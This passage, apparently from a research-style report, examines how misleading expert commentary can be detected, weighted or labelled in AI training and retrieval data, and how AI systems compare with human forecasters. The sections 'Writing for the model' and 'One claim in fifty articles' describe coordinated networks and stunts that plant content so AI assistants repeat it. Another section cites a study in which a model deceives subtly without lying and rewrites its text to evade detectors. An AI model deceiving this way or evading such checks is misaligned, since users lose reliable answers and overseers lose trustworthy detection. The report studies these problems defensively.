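Checking commentary against later events is the easiest method to automate, because prices, bankruptcies and corrected accounts are public. *Lie to me* (2026), which tries to detect evasive answers from company managers, treats a company's notice that it will file its accounts late as a "noisy but auditable" sign of trouble. Anyone can look up these notices, but honest companies also file late.

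A single wrong claim is weak evidence of deception, but a pattern of errors can be more informative. Suppose an analyst gets ten calls wrong, and nine of them are too favourable to companies that pay the analyst's bank. If each error were equally likely to be too favourable or too harsh, nine or more would be too favourable only about 1% of the time. The pattern would be good evidence of bias, but it wouldn't show whether the analyst was lying or sincerely liked the bank's clients.

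### The language of earnings calls

Company executives hold quarterly conference calls to discuss results and answer analysts' questions. *Detecting Deceptive Discussions in Conference Calls* (Larcker and Zakolyukina, 2012) tested whether word counts could identify calls about accounts that the company later had to correct. It analysed the remarks of chief executives in 17,150 cases and of finance chiefs in 16,032. The strictest of its four definitions of "deceptive" required the SEC to have charged the company or its executives with fraud or a material misstatement.

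Given one deceptive and one truthful call chosen at random, the models ranked the deceptive one higher 57% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best result was for chief financial officers under the strictest definition.

Phrases such as "you know" and "everybody knows" were more common in deceptive calls. For a finance chief, 19 more of them in a call of typical length went with roughly double the odds of deception, but finance chiefs used fewer than three on average. Other signs differed by job. Deceptive chief executives used extremely positive words more often and anxious words less often, while deceptive finance chiefs used more negations. A detector trained on one kind of speaker may therefore work poorly on another, or on analysts' written reports.

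The study also assumed that the executives knew the accounts were wrong. However, Efe, Sapra and Ahmed (2026) point out in *Do Earnings Calls Help Predict Financial Restatements?* that most corrections fix errors rather than fraud. They compared 109 calls that preceded a correction with 218 calls by similar companies. A model that read the transcripts ranked the call before a correction above a matched call 63% of the time. A model given only public facts, such as company size, losses and changes of auditor, did so 65% of the time. Adding the text to those facts did not improve the ranking, but the sample may have been too small to detect a useful gain.

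The text model relied heavily on what kind of company was speaking. Many of the corrections involved companies linked to SPACs, shell companies that raise money to buy a private business. Without those cases, the model was no longer clearly better than chance. "Cannabis" was among the words most associated with a correction, presumably because young companies in that industry often had to correct their accounts.

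A language model with 27 billion parameters did slightly better, at 67%. Although Efe and colleagues had masked the companies' names, the model could still name the exact stock ticker for 66% of the transcripts. Given only the company's name and the date of the call, it scored 65%. The model came out in 2026, after the corrections, so its training data may have shown which companies got into trouble. This is a serious problem for testing detectors on famous cases, since a model might flag Blodget's reports only because its training data covered the scandal.

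### Have language models made lie detection better?

The evidence so far suggests that automated detectors haven't made much difference. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 3,653 text-based detectors. Their average accuracy was 74.4% when half the statements were lies, close to the figure of about 70% that people achieve when they analyse statements by hand using structured methods. Language models that were only prompted for a verdict were about one percentage point less accurate than simple statistical models. Smaller language models trained for the task were 3.5 points more accurate than the statistical models.

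In the reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed, detectors were almost five points less accurate when tested on a different dataset from the one they learned on. Only 12% of the reports used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify, and fake reviews were the most common subject. The search covered studies only up to March 2025, so the review's average is weak evidence about the newest models.

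Accuracy also varies greatly with the material. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) cites an earlier study in which AI was only slightly better than chance on hotel reviews and opinions about friends, but nearly 80% accurate on statements from real trials. A high score on one kind of lie therefore doesn't reliably predict performance on research notes or foreign policy essays, and few of these studies test either.

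### Lies that the liars labelled

Researchers studying real experts rarely know who was lying, but in a game they can ask the players. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time, so a player can promise to support another and attack instead. In *It Takes Two to Lie*, Peskov, Cheng and colleagues (2020) had players mark each message as true or a lie before sending it, and recipients mark whether they believed it. Senders marked about 5% of the 17,289 messages as lies.

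The test games contained 207 lies. The recipients spotted 42 of them and the best model spotted 38, while both missed 137. Words such as "sincerely" and "frankly" were slightly more common in lies. Players and models did best when the liar made a specific promise about a move, which is the easiest kind of claim to check.

Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, got better results by also considering who would gain. They used Cicero, an AI system that plays Diplomacy about as well as people do, to estimate three things about each proposal:

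- how much the listener would gain by accepting it if the speaker kept the promise (the "bait")
- how much worse off the listener would be if the speaker broke the promise (the "switch")
- how much the speaker would gain if the listener accepted and the speaker followed a different plan (the "edge").

A small classifier used these estimates and the text of each message to flag likely lies. In a test on 1,000 messages containing 80 lies, it flagged 20 messages, and 19 were lies. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024, flagged 45.5% of the messages, and only 9.5% of those were lies. This was only slightly more accurate than flagging messages at random, which would be correct about 8% of the time. On a larger collection of games, 73% of the classifier's flags were correct.

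The classifier still missed 61 of the 80 lies, and 41 of the missed lies contained no specific proposal for it to evaluate. An essay that makes an enemy look weaker than it is would also give the classifier no proposal to evaluate. The method also needs a good estimate of what everyone stands to gain, which is possible when all the players can see the board. But a reader of a short seller's report usually doesn't know how large the author's bet is or when it will end.

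### Why most flagged reports would be honest

Suppose 2% of a developer's 100,000 reports are misleading, and a detector catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It would flag 1,600 of the 2,000 misleading reports and 9,800 of the 98,000 others, so only about 14% of the 11,400 flagged reports would be misleading.

The detector is of some use, because a flagged report is seven times as likely to be misleading as the average report. But treating every flag as proof would falsely accuse about six honest authors for every dishonest one. To make half the flags correct without catching fewer misleading reports, the developer would have to cut the false alarm rate from 10% to about 1.6%.

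Real detectors have done worse than this invented one. Under Larcker and Zakolyukina's strictest definition, 1.72% of the finance chiefs' calls were deceptive. When the model flagged roughly the most suspicious tenth of calls, it caught 27% of the deceptive ones and wrongly flagged just under 10% of the others, so fewer than 5% of its flags were correct. Its overall accuracy was 89%, lower than the 98% that a program would have achieved by never flagging anything.

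More recently, *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) used GPT-5.4 mini to rate how misleading claims were, using claims that the website PolitiFact had fact-checked. The model flagged over 90% of the false or mostly false claims, but also between a third and a half of the true or mostly true ones, depending on the cut-off. At those rates, only 4% or 5% of the flags on the 100,000 reports would be correct. Ordinary commentary might produce fewer false alarms, because fact-checkers tend to pick claims that sound doubtful.

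A second check can help a lot if it uses different evidence. Suppose the developer compares the 11,400 flagged reports with their authors' other statements, and this check has the same error rates as the first. It would flag 1,280 of the misleading reports and 980 of the honest ones, so 57% of its flags would be correct. The second check would add much less if both relied on the same feature, such as a promotional style. These figures also depend on the assumption that 2% of all reports are misleading.

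### Analysts with legal records

A developer could also look for authors who are more likely to mislead. *Analysts' Legal Records* tests one unusual sign among American share analysts, a legal record from outside work. About 11% of the 11,298 analysts in the sample had one, and around three-quarters of the offences were traffic violations.

Of 4,135 analysts, 4% had a disclosed case of misconduct at work, such as a customer dispute or a regulatory penalty. The rate was three percentage points higher for analysts with legal records than for comparable analysts without them. Analysts with legal records also had a larger gap between their optimistic ratings and their cautious earnings forecasts, which supports the view that this gap partly reflects self-interest.

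Screening analysts by legal record, though, would mostly flag people who had not committed misconduct at work. The figures imply that only roughly 6% or 7% of analysts with a record had done so. Analysts with a record also made more accurate earnings forecasts than other analysts, possibly because they kept getting information privately from company managers after a rule prohibited selective disclosure. A developer would have to search thousands of people's driving records to find these analysts, and removing their work would discard some of the better forecasts.

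### Working out who is right from who agrees

When many sources answer the same questions, a program can estimate which answers are true and which sources are reliable at the same time. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, describe a standard method. It gives each source a weight:

weight = *n* × *A* / (1 − *A*)

Here *A* is the source's accuracy and *n* is the number of possible wrong answers. For each answer, the program multiplies the weights of the sources that support it, then divides the product by the sum of the products for all answers to get the answer's probability. A source's accuracy is the average probability of its answers. Each calculation depends on the result of the other, so the program starts with a guess and repeats both until the results barely change.

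In Dong and colleagues' example, three sources disagree about where a researcher works. If their accuracies are 97%, 60% and 40%, and there are five possible wrong answers, their answers have weights of about 162, 7.5 and 3.3. Each of the three possible answers that no source gave has a weight of 1. The most accurate source's answer has about 92% of the total weight, so it has about a 92% chance of being right.

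Copying can reverse the result. The full example has five sources and five researchers. One source is right every time, but two others copy a source that is wrong about three of the researchers, so a simple majority vote is wrong about those three. Weighting by accuracy makes this worse if the program starts with every source rated 80% accurate. After one round, it would rate the copied source 98% accurate and the source that was always right 42% accurate.

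Dong and colleagues detect copying by looking for shared mistakes. Two independent sources with 60% accuracy would give the same wrong answer to a question only about 3% of the time, so a long list of identical errors suggests copying. A program can then give each copy less than a full vote. But this requires identifying which answers are wrong, and a widely copied falsehood may look true. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) adds that copying can be more complicated, as when several sources copy the same one or one copies another through intermediaries.

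The method also assumes that independent sources rarely make the same mistake, an assumption that can fail for expert commentary. Analysts with the same incentive can flatter the same company without copying one another, and investigators can all fall for the same forged clue. If the program wrongly treated such sources as copiers, the error would help, because their agreement isn't independent evidence. But the program would treat them as copiers only after something else had shown that they were wrong.

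A source's good record can also mislead the program. With five possible wrong answers, a source with 95% accuracy has a weight of 95, which beats two agreeing sources with 60% accuracy, whose combined weight is 56. An expert could build such a record by telling the truth until a lie was worth telling, and the lie would then outweigh two less accurate sources that contradicted it.

Developers could get the data for this method from public text, but they would have to reduce each report to answers that a program can compare. That is fairly easy for a report on which group carried out an attack, and much harder for an essay on whether a government is losing its resolve.

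### Tracing an answer to its sources

If a model gives a suspicious answer, its developer can look for the training documents behind it. The simplest way is to search the training corpus for the same wording. This can show that a claim was in the training data, and sometimes who published it first. The search misses paraphrases, and a match doesn't prove that the document caused the answer.

Another way to find which documents led to a model's answer is to estimate each document's influence from how training on it would change the model's parameters. If that change would also make the answer more probable, the document is a likely cause. These estimates are approximate, and they work badly when many documents make the same claim. Suppose 1,000 reports call a company's debt manageable, 500 call it dangerous, and the model's answers match those proportions. Removing one favourable report would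 lower the probability of "manageable" only from 66.67% to 66.64%. Each report would seem to have almost no influence, even though the favourable reports together produced the answer.

The most direct test is to retrain the model with the whole group of documents removed and see whether the answer changes. This can show that the group caused the answer, but it usually takes too much computing power to do for every suspicious answer. Outsiders can't do any of this without the training data, which most developers of commercial models don't publish.

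None of these methods can show that an author was insincere. For example, tracing an answer about Olympic Destroyer to an early report that blamed North Korea would lead to an analyst who believed the claim. Tracing also can't find documents that were never in the corpus, and their absence was apparently why ChatGPT was optimistic about Chinese companies. Tracing is most useful for deciding whose other statements and financial interests to examine.

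### Why half-truths survive fact-checking

Fact-checkers compare a statement with evidence, so a half-truth passes. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, explains that a logically sound claim can still mislead because readers infer more than it supports. For example, a fact-checker would have found nothing to correct in Blodget's statement that he hoped to hear more about 24/7 Media's software. Splitting a report into separate claims, a common first step in automatic checking, can make the problem worse because the misleading impression may come from how the claims fit together.

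False claims about numbers are much easier to detect. *SoK* cites VeriFin, a system that uses formal logic to check financial claims against companies' filings. It accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the systems it was compared with accepted between 6 and 92. A developer could use such a tool to catch invented revenue figures, but it wouldn't flag an accurate figure from an unrepresentative quarter.

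To catch a half-truth, a checker has to know what the author left out. *RCMN* (2026) found that models could often work out a message's purpose and likely effect on readers from the claim and a little context. They were considerably less reliable at identifying how the message misled, particularly when that depended on missing information. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), which studies news previews that are accurate but give the wrong impression of the full story, notes that most fact-checking research doesn't target this kind of deception.

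Misleading commentary is harder to detect than a misleading news preview, which can be checked against the full article. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) tested models that received summaries of PolitiFact's relevant work, and concluded that models need this kind of context to check claims reliably. Nobody has prepared such a summary for a new report on a small company, and if the missing fact is the author's private opinion, no web search will find it.

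Commentators can also revise their wording until a detector no longer flags it. In *Language Models can Subtly Deceive Without Lying*, Dogra, Pillutla and colleagues (2025) had a model act as a corporate lobbyist and draft amendments that helped a particular company without revealing which one, while strong language models tried to identify the company. When the lobbyist could replan and rewrite its amendments, its success rate rose by up to 40 percentage points. A commentator with access to the detector a developer uses could do something similar.

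### Deleting or labelling flagged text

Deleting the 11,400 flagged reports would cut the misleading share of the corpus from 2% to about 0.45%. It would also remove a tenth of the honest reports, and these probably wouldn't be a random sample. A detector that had learned to associate cannabis companies with bad accounts might remove most of the honest analysis of that industry. The remaining reports on those companies could then come from authors whose style the detector didn't recognise, including the more skilful liars.

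Labelling flagged commentary instead of deleting it lets a model learn from it. For example, a model can't learn that a bank flatters its clients if the developer has deleted the flattering reports. But a plain "misleading" label would be wrong 86% of the time, and the model might learn to distrust sound analysis. Recording what triggered the flag, such as "the author sold the same day", would be more accurate.

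A label also helps only if the model uses it well. *AuthorityBench* (2026) describes systems that train models on credibility labels or give less weight to documents from less reliable sources. Asking a model to rate documents itself may add little. In a preliminary test in *ConflictScore* (2026), a model's score on TruthfulQA rose only from 85.03 to 85.19 when it rated the trustworthiness of retrieved documents before revising its answers.

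Whether it is better to label or delete suspect commentary depends on how the developer uses the text. In pretraining, labelling is usually safer, because one wrongly flagged report among millions of documents does little harm and the model may learn something from the label. Deletion makes more sense in fine-tuning, where the developer wants the model to imitate the examples and can be selective. Labels also suit documents that a model retrieves, because the developer can change them at any time without retraining the model.

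If fifty websites carry one analyst's note, a developer can keep the original, record how widely it spread and remove the rest without deciding whether the analyst was honest. This would stop one opinion from looking like fifty, but it would miss thoroughly rewritten copies.

Labels are also easier to correct than deletions when the evidence changes. A developer who labelled Left's report on Evergrande after the tribunal's ruling, rather than deleting it, would have kept the warning and could have updated the label when the company failed.

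## How far can a model's judgement be trusted in a competitive field?

A model's summary of expert opinion is evidence of what experts have published, but weaker evidence of what they believe and weaker still of what is true. The best AI systems now forecast events about as accurately as expert human forecasters, so they can evidently make good estimates from a flawed public record. But they have shown this mostly on questions that get a clear answer within a few months, and many questions about a stock, a cyberattack or a rival state do not.

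### What experts say and what is true

Suppose chatbots had existed in May 2001 and an investor had asked one about Homestore. "Merrill Lynch rates it a buy" would have been a correct report of expert opinion but poor evidence that the shares would rise, since Blodget had allegedly told a client four days before his report that they were overdone. An investor who asked "Is Homestore a good buy?" might not have been able to tell whether the chatbot was reporting what experts said or predicting how the shares would perform.

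A percentage can be just as ambiguous. If a model gives a company a 70% chance of repaying its debts, the figure might reflect the seven reports out of ten that call the debt manageable, or how often similar companies have repaid. The investor could check the first by counting reports, but would have to follow many companies for years to check the second.

Experts can be very wrong even when nobody is trying to mislead anyone. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls that in the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock was struck by the fundamental disagreements among respected analysts about the Cold War. Even a perfect summary of their views would not have settled those disagreements.

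Users can reduce the confusion by asking two separate questions. In February 2018, for example, someone could have asked which countries analysts were blaming for the Olympic Destroyer attack and on what evidence, and then how likely each country was to be responsible. Good answers would have listed clues pointing to North Korea, China and Russia, then expressed little confidence in blaming any one of them.

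### One claim in fifty articles

Repetition can make one person's claim look like a consensus. Suppose a company is equally likely to be sound or in trouble, and an independent analyst judges such companies correctly 60% of the time. Fifty articles call the company sound, while two independent analysts warn that it is in trouble.

The fifty articles could be word for word the same in three different cases. If they were separate judgements, the company would almost certainly be sound, despite the two warnings. If they all repeat one analyst's judgement, there is one opinion in favour and two against, so the chance that the company is sound is 40%. If that analyst's bank would have praised the company whatever its condition, the articles are no evidence either way, and the chance is 31%.

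In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a real network of accounts in China that publishes promotional articles for paying clients, partly so that AI assistants will find them. When they asked Baidu's assistant, Wenxin, to rank road-bike brands, it described a hierarchy of "one king and four queens" in two of three attempts. The "king" was one of the network's clients. Of the 98 references behind Wenxin's answers, 51 had the client's brand or the hierarchy in their titles.

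Since June 2024, 188 of the network's accounts had published 1,185 articles naming the brand, under 716 titles. A user who followed Wenxin's references would have found page after page that seemed to confirm the answer. Checking an answer against its sources can't expose this problem, because the answer may describe the sources accurately.

Google's AI Overviews handled the same claim better, naming an established rival as king and attributing the client's title to commercial promotion. Tang and colleagues recommend that assistants treat pages from one coordinated group as dependent evidence and consider an account's history as well as the website it publishes on.

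### Training on what happened

Developers can also train a model to predict events rather than text. In one method, described in *Future-as-Label* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model reads only information from before an event and writes four forecasts, each with its reasoning and a probability. Once the outcome is known, a program scores the forecasts, and training makes the model more likely to reason in the ways that scored above the average of the four.

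A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. In the earlier example of 70 stocks rated "buy", 50 were good. A model that treated every "buy" as certain to be good would average 0.29, while one that gave each stock a 71% chance would average 0.20. The scoring therefore rewards a model for discounting the ratings by the right amount, even if nobody tells it why analysts exaggerate. Pretraining on the same reports would only reward the model for predicting the word "buy".

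This kind of training has improved forecasts. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) cites improvements of 5% to 10% in Brier scores, but warns that too much training can push a model's forecasts towards 0% or 100%. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) trained a small open model on more than 2,100 resolved questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. The model could search the web, but only for information published before each question's cutoff date. Training improved its calibration, the match between its probabilities and how often events happened, by 30% to 40%. On 265 questions, its error was 0.254, effectively the same as the 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, a model that is now about a year old. It cost about 5% as much.

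Scoring a model against outcomes is useful because an analyst's employer usually can't choose them. But commentary can temporarily move a price, as Andrew Left's tweet about Nvidia did. A model scored on the price two hours after the tweet would have learned to treat his commentary as reliable.

Rewarding a model for good outcomes can also reinforce bad reasoning, such as trusting Blodget's insincere but profitable "buy" rating on GoTo. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that rewarding a single outcome can teach a model to rationalise it. It also notes that outcomes arrive slowly, and that a model may have read the answers to old questions in pretraining. Developers can get a faster signal by rewarding the model for matching market prices, but it would then learn the traders' mistakes too.

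None of these studies seems to have tested whether a model trained on outcomes becomes better at discounting experts who have a conflict of interest. A natural next experiment would be to compare the model's response to such an expert before and after training.

### AI systems against expert forecasters

ForecastBench is an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting events. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction platforms.

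That result matters more than scores on the benchmark's other questions, which are generated automatically from data such as economic statistics and share prices. AI systems have an advantage on those questions because they can look up a lot of data. Questions from prediction platforms more often concern one-off events. However, forecasters can see the platform's crowd prediction for some of these, so a system can do well by staying close to it.

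Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the announcement. Its article *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts all date from 2024. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, it adds that many questions concern weather, sports and financial data. The company has an interest in human forecasters looking better than AI. On the first point, however, the Forecasting Research Institute also acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

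The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids this problem by giving people and AI systems the same new questions and hiding the human experts' forecasts so that the AI systems can't copy them. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference easily explained by chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20.03 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system in the summer of 2026.

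Metaculus's spring tournament was almost as close, with the professionals ahead by 1.25 points on 99 shared questions. They did better than the AI team on 64% of the questions, but many of the AI team's wins were larger.

These systems use the same public record as everyone else, including any misleading commentary in it, so their scores are good evidence that such commentary does not ruin forecasts in general. The scores are weaker evidence about any particular subject. A system could do well on 95 ordinary questions and badly on five where someone was trying to deceive it, and those five would barely lower its average. Researchers could score those questions separately once the deceptions came to light.

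The leading systems also do more than a typical chatbot. Cassi's system, for example, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, filters the results and combines several models' forecasts. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised ones. Even so, a user who asks for a summary of expert opinion may not get the estimate the same model would give if asked to forecast.

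### Which questions get clear answers

Every competitive field has some questions that events settle quickly and others that they may never settle:

| Subject | Usually clear within days or months | Slow to become clear, or never clear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A stock | Next quarter's earnings | Whether a successful recommendation was skill or luck |
| An intrusion | Whether a reported software flaw exists | Who ordered the attack |
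| A rival state | Whether an election takes place by a certain date | What the government would have done if provoked |

Finance has the clearest outcomes, so both training and testing should work best there. In security, they should work better for technical claims than for identifying attackers. A model with a good record of predicting which software flaws attackers will exploit may still be poor at identifying who the attackers are.

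Geopolitical forecasts can be very accurate about whether a public event will happen by a given date, but decision-makers often need to know what would happen if they acted differently. If a government sends weapons to an ally and no war follows, nobody can observe what would have happened without the weapons. Alexander writes that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions ("if A happens, will B?") when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts at the institute thought the systems were still worse at these questions than the best human forecasters.

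Even an accurate conditional forecast may not reveal a cause. In Alexander's example, a bad economy might follow an opposition victory because the economy was already bad and voters blamed the government. Researchers at the institute are studying this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which, unlike in a real crisis, they can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

Some forecasts also fail because the best evidence is private. Alexander reports that in summer 2026, top forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of mathematics' famous Millennium Problems that year. AI then solved one. The companies' unreleased models were probably better evidence than anything forecasters could read.

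### Writing for the model

Many businesses now write for language models. If investors or intelligence analysts rely on models to read for them, an expert can influence a rival by influencing what the rival's model finds. The expert can also ask the same model a question and see whether its answer has changed, which is much easier than finding out what a human rival believes.

Small experiments have shown that a little text can be enough to mislead a model. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the reporter Thomas Germain describes inventing a ranking of technology journalists by hot dog eating skill and putting himself first. Google and ChatGPT were repeating it within 24 hours. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reports a similar test in which four AI search tools cited an invented concept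 within a week. The researchers' posts on other topics mostly had no such success. An invented subject has no other sources to contradict it, and similar gaps in news coverage may explain why chatbots cited the Pravda network.

Businesses do this to sell products. Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, reported that companies selling peptides had spammed a Reddit forum to influence the two services' answers. Companies also commonly publish lists of the "best" products with their own at the top. Peec AI's *Self-promotional listicles analysis* found that about 11% of 232,000 citations in AI answers about software went to lists in which companies ranked their own products, though the figure for ChatGPT was only about 4%. Peec AI sells data on how AI systems mention brands, so it has a reason to make the practice look important. A citation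 also doesn't prove that a list changed the recommendation.

Tang and colleagues studied the largest measured case here, a network of 1,985 accounts that published 466,357 promotional articles. On Bilibili, one of its three platforms, the median account had nine followers, so few people read the articles directly. Network accounts wrote 4.5% of the 1,580 pages that nine AI assistants cited when answering nine product questions. Counting copies on other sites and every page that named the client raised the share to 20%, but that figure includes genuine news coverage.

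The effect on recommendations is less clear. In a larger set of questions, the assistants named the network's clients in 52% of answers and the leading brands in 68%. Clients that published more articles were not named more often. Answers named a client 59% of the time when a page they cited did, and 15% of the time otherwise, but a well-known client would appear in more pages and more answers anyway. Most answers about one client, a stock-advice company, also mentioned its regulatory penalty.

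The network's articles changed after Chinese television exposed the business in March 2026. Rankings made up 50% of the promotional articles on its main Bilibili accounts in December 2025, but only 18% in September 2026. That September, the bicycle campaign switched largely to other formats, especially articles that called existing rankings or AI answers misleading and then claimed to give the brand's real standing. These articles could have misled a model that had learned to discount rankings and rely on corrections.

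Simple defences may still reduce the worst manipulation, though half-truths in sober prose would be harder to flag. In the simulated shop used by *E-GEO* (2025), a short instruction to flag questionable content put overt manipulation at a disadvantage, and product descriptions optimised under that instruction became less manipulative.

These sellers want customers, and there seems to be no documented case of a trader or security expert writing for models to mislead a competitor. But the same methods would work for that purpose. About 14% of the network's articles for its less well-known clients promoted financial services, and a small company's shares may have as little independent coverage as an obscure product.

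### Do the distortions cancel out?

There is a good argument for worrying less about misleading commentary. A model processes far more sources than any person can read, and those sources have competing interests. One bank praises a company while a short seller attacks it, and two hostile governments expose each other's lies. Human readers face the same commentary with less time to compare sources. AI systems could hardly forecast as well as experts do if the distortions didn't largely cancel out.

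Biases from competing interests can cancel out. Suppose ten software companies each publish a ranking that puts their own product first but orders the other nine honestly. The best product comes first on its maker's list and second on the other nine, for an average rank of 1.9. The second-best product averages 2.7, and the worst 9.1. A model that averaged the lists would recover the true order, even though nine of the ten companies lied about which product was best.

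Something like this may already be happening. *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors* examined Google's AI answers to 100 questions about business products between April and June 2026. Ray argues there that a company that ranks itself first may be helping the rivals on its list. Companies could respond by leaving strong rivals off their lists, which would make the averages much less informative.

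The ten lists don't help a buyer judge whether any of the products is worth having, because every company gains if the answer is yes. Banks also compete over whose clients look best, but most of them benefit when people buy shares, and their analysts seldom issue negative ratings. Security companies disagree about whose product works, but they all gain when customers fear attacks. Arms makers compete for contracts but share an interest in a large defence budget.

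Reading more commentary makes a shared bias harder to notice. Suppose every analyst overestimates a company's value by 10%, with a typical random error of 20%. Averaging ten independent analysts reduces the random error to about 6%, and averaging a thousand reduces it to less than 1%. The 10% bias remains in both averages, but the larger one looks far more precise.

Opposed interests don't guarantee a good answer either. Reading rival countries' state media together, for example, did not bring models' answers about disputed territories closer to Wikipedia's. One side may also get much more coverage. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) found that AI search tools mentioned the most popular fifth of brands 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. The link with popularity was about as strong without web search, so it seems to come at least partly from training. Popular brands may deserve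 some of this attention, but models could easily miss a sound objection from a lesser-known company.

Metaculus's tournaments show that pooling forecasts helps only up to a point. In spring 2026, the best AI system alone trailed the professionals by 4.51 points, while teams of two to ten systems trailed by about two. In the summer, a team of the ten best systems trailed by 0.26 points, while all 274 together trailed by 12.08. Adding weaker forecasters made the team worse, so a model needs some way to tell good sources from bad ones, and more commentary doesn't provide it.

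People face the same problem, and in some ways a model is better placed to deal with it. When asked, it can read every footnote in a bank's reports, or compare thousands of ratings with the forecasts issued alongside them. But professional investors can sometimes call the analyst and hear a franker view. They also make different mistakes from one another, whereas a thousand funds that consult the same model may all make the same mistake at once if its answers rely on one self-serving claim.
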